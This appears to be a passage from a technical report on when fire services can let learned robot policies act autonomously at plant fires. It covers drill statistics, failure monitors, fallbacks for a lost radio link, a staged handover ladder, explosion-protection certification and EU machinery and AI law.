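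Confidence of 92 percent may be hard to justify for a disaster-response robot. Bishop and colleagues consider substantial confidence in a complete absence of dangerous flaws reasonable for some vehicles doing simple work in protected surroundings, but not for cars on public roads. A robot using a learned policy in a burning plant is closer to the car. Even a small chance that a safety claim is wrong can also greatly increase the overall risk. Strigini (2025) gives the example of a claim that accidents happen once in 10 million missions, with a 10 percent chance that the claim is wrong and the true rate is one in 100. The overall risk is then about one in 1,000 per mission, nearly all of it from the chance that the claim is wrong.

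Testing each function separately gives more results per day. Technicians can try the grip hundreds of times without driving the robot across the yard, and every mission tests the driving even if there is no valve to turn. But the failure rates add up. If finding, reaching, gripping, turning and checking the valve each fail up to 1 percent of the time, the whole task may fail up to 5 percent of the time. To keep the total below 1 percent, each function would have to stay below 0.2 percent, which takes 1,497 tests of each without a failure. Separate tests also miss problems between functions, such as a robot that arrives safely but at an angle from which its arm cannot turn the wheel. Separate tests are a good way to find faults early, but the final test should cover the whole task.

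Drills are the most practical answer to the shortage of missions. At three minutes each, 299 valve attempts take about 15 hours instead of six years. A service could repeat them for every version it puts into use if it released only one or two a year. Drills lack the variety of real fires, and 299 clean attempts at one valve are weak evidence about other valves, so technicians should spread the attempts over many valves, positions and kinds of damage.

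Simulation can easily add variety to the tests, if engineers know how far to trust it. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies how to combine a few real trials with many simulated ones to estimate real performance. A natural approach is to run some of the same attempts in simulation and on the real robot, measure how often the simulator gets the result wrong, and correct the estimate. This works only for situations that the real trials include. If nobody has tested the real robot on a seized, burnt valve, more simulated trials won't show how wrong the simulator is about that case.

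In *shadow mode*, the robot records what the policy would have done while a person drives, which provides evidence from real missions before any handover. This works best for single judgements. For example, before the operator touches a valve, the log can store which valve the policy would have chosen, and the crew can later check that choice against the plant's records. Shadow mode can also show how often a warning system would have raised a false alarm.

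Shadow mode provides much less evidence about movements, because the recording never shows where the policy's own choices would have led. A ten-minute mission may contain 600 recorded decisions, but they come from one building and one fire, so they provide far less evidence than 600 independent tests would.

Engineers can also use *regression testing*, replaying old missions to each new version to look for decisions that have got worse. This takes minutes and puts nobody at risk, but it has the same weakness as shadow mode, because the recording follows what the original driver did, whatever the new version would have done. Poor results are a good reason to reject a version, but a version that passes is only ready for drills.

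Old and new versions should attempt the same set-ups in the drill yard. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) compares policies in this way, counting only the scenarios in which one succeeds and the other fails. If a new version never failed where the old one succeeded, 59 paired drills would show with 95 percent confidence that it was no more than five percentage points worse. That margin is too wide for a 1 percent target, but the drills would reveal a badly damaged skill within a day.

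### Limits around an imperfect policy

Since a fire service cannot prove that a learned policy is safe enough on its own, engineers can surround it with simpler software. In an arrangement Salako and Muhammad describe for self-driving cars, a *doer* proposes actions, a *checker* accepts or rejects them, and a *fallback* takes over after a rejection. At the valve, the learned policy would propose arm movements. The checker would reject any that were too forceful or too fast, or that left a permitted area around the valve, and the fallback might then loosen the grip and draw the arm back.

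The checker and fallback can be far simpler than the policy. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) notes that functions such as bringing a vehicle to a safe stop can be built without machine learning, so engineers can verify them by conventional methods. The checker and fallback also stay the same when the policy is retrained, so much of the evidence for them still applies.

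A speed limit is one example of a simple check. A robot that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at two metres per second squared needs about 45 centimetres to stop from one metre per second, but only 8 centimetres from 0.3 metres per second. At the lower speed it also hits with about one-eleventh of the energy, which matters for a vehicle that weighs more than 2.5 tons. Limiting the arm's force similarly protects the valve stem, although a limit low enough to protect every stem may leave the arm too weak to turn a seized valve.

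If the policy proposes something dangerous in 5 percent of missions and the checker catches 90 percent of those cases, 0.5 percent of missions remain dangerous. Bishop and colleagues warn that adding a checker does not reduce the evidence needed for statistical proof in this way, because nobody can measure how well it works apart from the particular vehicle. Smoke that hides a pipe from the policy may also hide it from the checker. Retraining may lead the policy to make different mistakes, which the checker catches less often.

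For this reason, the most valuable limits do not depend on the robot seeing anything. A mechanical clutch that slips at a set force, or a motor that cannot exceed a set speed, works in thick smoke and with any policy. Relying on a permitted area takes more trust, because the robot has to know where it is.

The robot can turn the wrong valve while staying within all of these limits on force, speed and area, so a person should confirm the valve before the robot touches it.

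### How well robots detect their own failures

Some failures begin while the robot is still within all its limits, for example when the gripper starts to slip. Several research groups have built monitors designed to detect such failures, or to detect when the robot is in a situation unlike its training data.

Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, trained a monitor on a robot's successful and failed runs. One part estimates from camera images whether the run is going wrong, and the other predicts the result of each proposed series of movements before the robot makes it. They measured the monitor's *balanced accuracy*, which is the average of the share of failures it detects and the share of successful runs it doesn't flag. Random guessing would score 0.5. On a real robot, the monitor scored 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes. The image-based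 part took under 10 milliseconds on a powerful data-centre chip, and the prediction added about 14 more.

An accuracy of 0.80 is useful when the policy fails often, as it did here in 25 to 50 percent of runs, but much less useful when failures are rare. Suppose the monitor catches 80 percent of failures and wrongly stops 20 percent of good runs, and the policy fails once in 100 missions. In 1,000 missions, the monitor would catch eight of the ten failures and raise 198 false alarms, or about 25 for every real one. The operator might well start to ignore the alarms. Engineers can set the monitor to raise fewer alarms, but it will then miss more failures.

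The alarm also has to come early enough. In Liu and colleagues' simulated tests, the first alarm came on average 41 percent of the way through a failed run, counting missed failures as if the alarm had come at the end. That is probably early enough for a gripper that slips slowly, but there is no such warning before a tool is dropped.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, built a monitor that needs no recordings of failures, which are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect. It raises an alarm if the policy's internal response to a picture differs too much from its responses to the training data. It also checks whether each new plan agrees with the overlapping part of the previous one, since a policy that is having trouble tends to keep changing its plan. The researchers gave the monitor a single score for catching failures and avoiding false alarms, where 1 is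 perfect. It scored 1.00 on a kitchen task with one robot policy. On a task with cups, it scored 0.93 with that policy and 0.63 with another. A fire service would therefore have to test the monitor again with its own policy and valves.

A thesis, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), reports that a monitor called Sentinel caught over 97 percent of unknown failures in simulation and on real robots. That figure does not account for false alarms. One part of Sentinel checks whether the robot's successive plans agree, and the other uses a vision-language model to track the task's progress. When Liu and colleagues tested the first part alone on their three real tasks, its balanced accuracy was only 0.55 to 0.72, so much of Sentinel's success may come from the vision-language model or from easier tasks.

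None of these experiments involved smoke or fire. A monitor that relies on the same camera as the policy may fail at the same time as the policy, and one that compares images with training data might raise an alarm throughout every real fire. These monitors are good enough to justify having the robot pause and ask the operator, but a fire service should not rely on them as its only protection.

### When the radio link fails

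A robot under supervised autonomy can keep working after its link fails, but nobody can then stop it. The usual fallback is to stop moving. Wu and colleagues' humanoid, for example, holds the last safe command when a data stream goes stale. This is sensible for a humanoid that has to keep its balance, but a vehicle that kept repeating its last steering command would soon hit something.

Stopping is not always safe either. Heat beside a burning reactor may destroy the robot or ignite its battery, and a heavy vehicle could block a corridor that firefighters need as a way out. The right fallback depends on where the robot is and what it is doing, as these examples for a plant fire show.

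| When the link fails | Danger of stopping | A possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| On an escape route | The robot blocks the way out | Back up to the last wide place and pull over |
| Beside a hot reactor | Heat damages the robot or ignites its battery | Retreat along the route it came by |
| Halfway through turning a valve | The sprays get too little water | Finish the turn if the operator had approved it, then let go |
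| Cooling a tank with water | The tank heats up again | Keep spraying the last approved target |

Each of these fallbacks can also go wrong. The route back may have collapsed, or the robot may run over its own hose. Finishing the turn is a mistake if the commander was trying to call it off when the link failed. The crew should therefore choose the fallback before the robot goes in and, while the link still works, change it as the robot moves.

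The robot also needs a limit on how long it waits for a lost signal to return before retreating. In the 2015 DARPA contest, the fast radio connection dropped out for up to 30 seconds at a time, and a robot that retreated at every gap would not have finished any of its tasks. It might stop driving after half a second without a signal and begin its retreat after 30 seconds, or sooner if its temperature rises. The Korean robot keeps cool by spraying itself with water, so losing its water supply should trigger a retreat even when the radio is working.

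Crews can test how the robot responds to a lost link by cutting the link at random moments during drills. At two minutes each, 299 cuts take only about ten hours. Some cuts should come while the robot is gripping something or standing in a doorway, because a fallback that works in an open yard may fail in either situation.

### A handover ladder for the valve task

The table illustrates how a fire service could combine these tests and limits for opening a valve. It is not an existing standard. The numbers come from the 95 percent limits above, which require 59 attempts without a failure to show a failure rate below 5 percent and 299 to show one below 1 percent.

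| Stage | Entry test | Permitted conditions | Who approves | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operation, with the policy in shadow mode | Crew passes a timed valve course; fallback works in 59 surprise link cuts | Any job suitable for a remotely driven robot | Incident commander | A failed fallback takes the robot out of service |
| Assisted operation: software lines up the gripper and limits force | 59 clean drills on at least 20 set-ups | Operator drives and can switch the help off | Head of the robot unit | Any push above the force limit |
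| Supervised autonomy on water valves | 299 drills without a dangerous failure on at least 60 set-ups, all with one software version | Operator confirms the valve; clear picture; working link; nobody nearby | Safety officer independent of the maker for each version; incident commander for each use | One dangerous failure; interventions in more than one use in ten; any retraining, until the new version passes the same drills |
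| Supervised autonomy beside a reactor or burning tank | 59 clean real uses at the stage above | As above, with a fallback chosen for that spot | As above, plus an engineer from the plant | One dangerous failure anywhere in the fleet |

The ladder stops short of full autonomy because people still choose the valve. It also allows for harmless failures, such as a robot giving up and backing away. Counting these as dangerous would encourage engineers to build robots that never give up.

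The last step would be slow for a small fleet. If one mission in four involved a water valve, four robots with arms would record 12 uses a year and need almost five years to reach 59. A fleet of 36 would need under seven months. Several fire services could reach 59 sooner by pooling their records, but only if all their robots ran the same software version throughout. Even then, 59 clean uses on water valves would be only indirect evidence of how a robot would perform on a valve beside a reactor.

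A stricter service could demand 299 real uses, but it would probably never leave remote operation. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) defend a compromise for cars, in which a company starts with less statistical confidence but commits to careful engineering and strict monitoring in use. That commitment may weaken once the robots are in service and popular. Writing down in advance what sends a function back a stage makes it harder to explain away a failure afterwards. Whether the law treats a retrained robot as a new machine depends on the rules for approving changed systems.

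### What the robot has to beat

A commander's alternatives to an imperfect robot are a remote operator, a crew sent inside, or no action. The amount of evidence the robot needs depends on which of these are available.

Suppose a burning tank has a 30 percent chance of bursting if its water sprays stay off and a 2 percent chance if someone opens the valve that feeds them. A remote operator fails to open the valve in 4 percent of attempts, without doing further damage. For a pessimistic estimate of the autonomous robot's risk, assume that it fails at the highest rate consistent with its drill results and that every failure bursts the tank.

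| Choice | Chance that the tank bursts |
|---|---|
| No action | 30% |
| Autonomous robot with 20 clean drills | 16% |
| Autonomous robot with 299 clean drills | 3.0% |
| Remote operator | 3.1% |

While the radio works, 20 clean drills are far too few to justify replacing the operator, and even after 299 the robot is only about equal to the operator. If steel walls block the signal and nobody can go in, the same 20 drills are enough to make the robot a much better choice than doing nothing. This comparison assumes that the drills resembled the fire, and the 30 percent would be a commander's guess under pressure, but the gap between 16 and 30 percent leaves some room for error.

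A crew sent inside might open the valve in 99 percent of attempts, which would reduce the chance of a burst to 2.3 percent, the lowest of all the options. The calculation favours sending people in only because it leaves out the risk to the firefighters standing next to the tank. When that risk is included, a robot with a clearly higher failure rate can be the better choice. Remote operation already keeps firefighters away from the tank wherever the link holds.

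Waiting can also be a reasonable choice. At the German chemical plant, the reactor was dangerous but stable enough for the team to spend days preparing. With that much time, a commander would have had little reason to rely on a policy backed by only 20 failure-free drills.

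## Rules and standards: what must be shown before a learning robot enters a plant

A fire service may not be free to send a learning robot into a plant, even if it trusts its own drills. The robot may need certificates for use in explosive gas and for machinery safety, and Europe is adding requirements for AI. These rules mostly cover the robot's hardware and the functions that protect people, so a robot could meet all of them and still be bad at opening valves. From January 20, 2027, EU law also appears to forbid an autonomous robot from working once its supervisor has lost contact with it, which is stricter than engineers might expect.

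### Sparks, hot surfaces and gas

A robot can cause the explosion its crew wants to prevent. Motors and relays make sparks, batteries and processors get hot, steel tracks can strike sparks from concrete, and plastic parts build up static charge. Hydrogen needs only about 0.02 millijoules to ignite, roughly one-fiftieth the energy of a static shock a person can barely feel.

Europe has two directives on explosive atmospheres, known as ATEX after the French term. One covers equipment, and the other covers employers, who must divide their plants into zones.

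| Zone for gas | When explosive gas is present | Permitted equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Continuously, for long periods or often | Category 1 |
| 1 | Occasionally in normal operation | Categories 1 and 2 |
| 2 | Rarely, and then only briefly | Categories 1, 2 and 3 |

Under Europe's ATEX rules, an independent body must examine electrical equipment for zones 0 and 1, while manufacturers can assess equipment for zone 2 themselves. A certificate from IECEx, an international scheme based on similar technical standards, makes approval easier in many countries but does not replace ATEX approval in Europe.

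Engineers can put the electronics in a flameproof housing, which is strong enough to contain an internal explosion. They can also limit the electrical energy so that even a faulty circuit cannot ignite the gas. The certificate states which gases the design is safe in and how hot its surfaces can get. Class T4, for example, means the surfaces get no hotter than 135°C.

Zones and certificates suit a working plant better than a disaster. The zones cover routine operation and foreseeable leaks, so after a tank bursts, gas may reach places that the plant's map shows as safe. Certificates cover surrounding air of −20 to 40°C unless they state a wider range. Even with water cooling, the air around the Korean robot is about 50°C, which is above the default range. A robot that can survive heat is not necessarily safe in gas, and a robot at a chemical fire may need both properties.

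Most certified ground robots are small inspection machines, such as ExRobotics' ExR-2 and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' EX ROVR, both certified for zone 1. Chinese companies also sell explosion-protected firefighting robots.

A certificate covers one particular design, but staged autonomy may require new hardware. A fire service that buys a remotely driven robot now may want radar, thermal cameras and a faster processor in three years. Drilling a cable hole in a flameproof housing can invalidate the certificate, as can installing a computer that makes the housing hotter. The disposable sensor module that the Darmstadt researchers proposed would need its own certificate, as would an extra flashlight like the one they mounted on the arm. The simplest solution is to order the robot with spare space, power and cooling inside its certified housing. Retraining alone should not affect the certificate,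 provided the new software doesn't overheat the processor or switch off a protective function.

### Test courses for response robots

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has developed test courses for response robots, and the standards organisation ASTM International has published many of them. Each test measures one ability, such as climbing stairs, crossing ramps, reading an eye chart through the camera or keeping radio contact around a corner. Much of the equipment is simple enough for a fire service to build.

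Robots typically repeat a task 10 to 30 times. A common target is a success rate of at least 80 percent, shown with 80 percent confidence. Eight runs without a failure meet this target, because a robot that failed 20 percent of the time would complete eight in a row only 17 percent of the time. Thirty runs without a failure put the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate at 9.5 percent. That is enough to choose between two robots, but it is far above the 1 percent limit that the previous section suggested for supervised autonomy.

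The tests are designed for robots whose functions are mostly controlled by a remote operator, though testers can also use them for assistance software and autonomous behaviour. They could therefore show whether a policy drives a robot up stairs as reliably as a trained crew does. They do not show how a learned policy copes with unfamiliar situations or what retraining has changed. Because the designs are public, engineers can build a course and train the policy on it, so a perfect score may only mean that the robot has learned that course. An assessor would have to vary the layout and keep the new version secret.

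National fire-service standards offer little more help with learned autonomy. In 2019, the US National Fire Protection Association published NFPA 2400, which covers small drones but not ground robots. China's general technical standard for fire robots dates from 2010, long before today's learned policies. Japanese guidance from 2019 helps plant owners map their hazardous areas more precisely, which can allow ordinary electronics in more of the plant. The Korean fire agency's public plan has no criterion for handing over a task.

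### Which learned functions need an outside assessor

Europe has the most detailed requirements for machines that learn. A maker has to meet them to sell a robot in the EU, but they do not bind a Korean fire service that uses a Korean robot at home. The main law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from January 20, 2027. It exempts machines specially designed for military or police use but has no exemption for fire services. The Korean robot is based on a military vehicle, but a version built for firefighting would probably not be exempt.

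Makers can assess most machines themselves, but a *notified body* must examine software with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that uses machine learning to perform a safety function. A notified body is an independent assessor approved by a national government. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm that this examination is obligatory.

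A safety function reduces a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. Software that stops the robot when someone steps in front of it performs a safety function, but a policy that turns a valve normally does not, even though a wrong turn could be dangerous. A maker could therefore put a learned valve policy inside programmed limits on force and speed and do its own assessment of the whole robot. This rewards the safest design, but nobody independent has to check the part of the robot whose behaviour is hardest to predict.

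Many autonomous fire robots would probably need an outside assessor anyway. An autonomous mobile machine has to work inside a protected enclosure, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both. Crews can't enclose a burning plant with guards before the robot goes in, so the robot would need these devices, which would likely need machine learning to recognise a person in smoke.

"Self-evolving" has no official definition, according to the Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions*, so it is unclear whether the term covers a policy that engineers have trained on recordings and then frozen. The institute, whose certification branch is a notified body, applies the term to any machine-learning software that relies on generalisations from data, even if all the training took place before use. It sells type examinations, so it benefits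 from a broad definition.

The law's explanatory recitals, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), give some support to both sides. They exclude software "incapable of learning or evolving" that only carries out programmed functions. A frozen policy cannot learn during use, but nobody programmed its behaviour either. The Danish reading seems better because the recitals justify outside assessment partly by the software's dependence on data and its opacity, and a frozen policy still has both.

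Makers may have to wait for an official answer. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, from a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission's expert group approved four chapters of its own guide on November 5, 2026, but that the chapters on AI safety functions and autonomous mobile machines were unfinished. The group's guide will not be binding. Makers also lack harmonised standards, the official technical standards that let them presume a product complies. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, reported in August that none yet covered AI under the Regulation.

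### Supervision and lost signals

Some requirements of the European Union's Machinery Regulation apply to the control system of any robot that can learn, whoever assesses it:

- The robot must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must be possible to correct the robot at all times.
- The robot has to record data on its safety-related decisions, which the maker must ensure are kept for a year, and a log of safety-software versions for five years.
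- Neither the robot nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during learning, in a way that could create a hazard.

The last requirement allows limited learning during a mission. For example, a robot could learn to mark ground as unsafe but never as safe. The required records are only for showing authorities that the robot complies, so a fire service would need a separate arrangement for training data.

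Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine also needs a *supervisory function*, which sends information and alerts to a remote supervisor. The supervisor need not watch all the time and can use this function only to start the robot, stop it or move it to a safe position. Correcting the robot's grip on a valve would require a separate remote-control mode, so a maker that wants to learn from such interventions has to build that mode.

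The supervisor must also be able to see the working area, directly or indirectly, before using these commands. Read literally, this rule would prevent a supervisor whose screen shows only smoke from sending the robot to safety, although the emergency stop must always work. A thermal or radar image might count as seeing indirectly.

The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive. This most naturally means that an autonomous robot has to stop work when its radio link fails. The robot then couldn't finish an approved task behind steel walls that block the signal, which would rule out one of the most valuable uses of autonomy.

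Remotely driven machines must likewise stop automatically if a confirming signal does not arrive within a set time. But the Regulation also requires that a lost connection not lead to a hazardous situation, and a robot that stopped in the firefighters' only exit would create one. A maker could argue in its risk assessment that backing out of the corridor is part of stopping safely. This argument would be weaker if only the robot or the tank were in danger, because the Regulation defines a hazard as a possible source of injury or damage to health.

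### The AI Act after the 2026 changes

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places heavy duties on makers of *high-risk* AI. As adopted, it treated AI in a product as high-risk if the AI was either a safety component or the product itself, and another EU product law required outside assessment. A learned person detector would meet both conditions, but a policy for operating a valve within programmed limits probably would not, since machinery law lets the maker assess it.

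On May 19, 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on this classification, which Ahmadi and Haas (2026) describe as clarifying existing duties without creating new ones. Two months later, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed the law itself, removing machinery from the list of products to which the high-risk duties apply directly. The Commission now has to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including ones on human oversight, training data and the reporting of serious incidents.

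*Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German occupational-safety body KAN, notes that this amendment was long contentious. As EUROGIP points out, the stated aim is to reorganise the duties rather than remove them, but the effect depends on requirements the Commission has yet to write.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| January 20, 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including outside assessment of learned safety functions |
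| December 2, 2027 | AI Act duties for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as dispatching emergency crews |
| August 2, 2028 | New AI requirements for machinery, and AI Act duties for high-risk AI in certain other products |

A fire robot could still come directly under the AI Act because equipment for explosive atmospheres remains on the list. An electrical robot for zone 1 already needs outside assessment, and the 2026 law counts a component as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property. A learned driving policy on such a robot might therefore be high-risk, even if machinery law alone would let the maker assess it. The maker may not be able to avoid this classification by arguing that the policy only automates driving, which the law's recitals do not treat as a safety function, because the definition also covers dangerous failures.

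The robot's purpose could also bring it under the Act. Hyundai Motor Group and its partners envision a system that assesses a fire and sets priorities. If it also decided where to send crews, it would come close to the emergency dispatching that the Act lists as high-risk.

### When retraining needs new approval

Each retraining weakens the statistical evidence from a robot's safety record, but European Union law often requires no new outside assessment. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, a change is a *substantial modification* only if the maker did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either new protective devices that alter the safety control system or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

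Retraining that the maker planned does not meet the first condition. According to the recitals in the Council of the European Union's text, the original risk assessment should cover foreseen software updates. Different changes would likely be treated as follows.

| Change | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Maker retrains the valve policy as planned | No new outside assessment, if the original risk assessment covers the change |
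| Maker retrains a learned person detector | The notified body has to approve the change if it may affect compliance |
| Fire service retrains the valve policy without the maker, and the robot then needs a new protective device that alters its safety controls | Substantial modification; the service takes on the maker's legal duties |
| Fire service retrains the valve policy without the maker, but no new protection is necessary | Not a substantial modification, even if the robot has become worse at the task |

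A maker that retrained its person detector every month might need a new approval each time. This is a strong reason to leave safety functions unchanged and retrain only the robot's other skills. The last row shows a gap in the law, since a policy could lose half its skill at turning valves without triggering a new assessment. A fire service should therefore write into the purchase contract that every update must pass the service's own drills.

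### Who answers for the robot's decisions

When a person drives the robot, it is fairly easy to tell who made a mistake. The commander chose the valve, the operator turned it, and the maker is responsible if the robot did not carry out a command. Under supervised autonomy, the operator is still responsible for confirming the right valve, but less responsible for how the robot moves. Under full autonomy, the commander would mainly be responsible for deciding to use the robot and for setting its limits.

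The incident commander's authority comes from national or local law and does not pass to a machine. To exercise that authority, the commander has to know what the robot is about to do while there is still time to stop it. The Machinery Regulation requires such robots to explain their planned actions clearly, where relevant. It also directs makers to avoid designs that need long periods of concentrated monitoring, which is consistent with the experiments on operators' attention.

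A commander may have some freedom to use an uncertified robot in a disaster. The EU's 1989 directive on safety at work exempts certain civil-protection activities that inevitably conflict with its rules. In a 2005 case about Hamburg's firefighters, however, the EU's Court of Justice limited this exemption to exceptional events. It would not cover ordinary call-outs or drills, and the robot's maker must still comply with product law.

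The EU's Seveso III directive requires operators of plants with the largest quantities of dangerous substances to have an internal emergency plan and to give the authorities information for emergency planning outside the site. These duties become more important as the robot makes more decisions itself. A plant engineer watching the camera picture may notice that a drawing is out of date, as the crisis team at the German plant could have done, but a robot might follow the drawing to the wrong valve.

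Makers face wider liability under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, and courts can consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. An injured worker must prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes, so a chemical company could not use it to claim for a burst tank. A fire service that substantially modifies a robot outside the maker's control can become liable as its manufacturer, which is a serious disadvantage of training its own policies.

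### Strict approval or earlier use

Several industry associations have asked the EU to postpone outside assessment of learned safety functions until at least 24 months after the Commission finishes its guidance on the subject. Even if that guidance appeared at the end of 2026, assessment would not start before the end of 2028. The European Trade Union Confederation, or ETUC, opposes the delay.

The makers' complaint is reasonable, because they have to prepare for an assessment whose central term has no official definition. But postponing the assessment would leave them to judge their own person detectors during the first years of use, when they have the least experience. Firefighters and plant workers near the robot would bear the risk, and the experiments with emergency guide robots suggest that some of them would trust the robot too much.

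Delay also puts lives at risk, because crews keep entering dangerous buildings in the meantime. South Korea loses about 3.5 firefighters a year. If autonomous robots could prevent one in ten of those deaths, a two-year delay in a country with similar losses would lead to 0.7 additional deaths on average. But remote operation could probably prevent many of the same deaths without waiting for learned safety functions to be approved. The case for strict assessment of autonomy is therefore stronger than it would be if crews had no robots at all.

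A robot must be approved before fire services take it to a call-out, because the emergency procedures in the EU's Machinery Regulation would not cover a single plant fire. They apply only to designated goods, and only when the EU has declared an emergency in its internal market.

It would be better to reform the rule on lost contact than the requirement for outside assessment. Lawmakers could allow a robot to finish one action that a person has already approved, or to retreat along a known route, once an assessor has tested that behaviour with the link cut. The robot could then keep working where a remote operator cannot control it.
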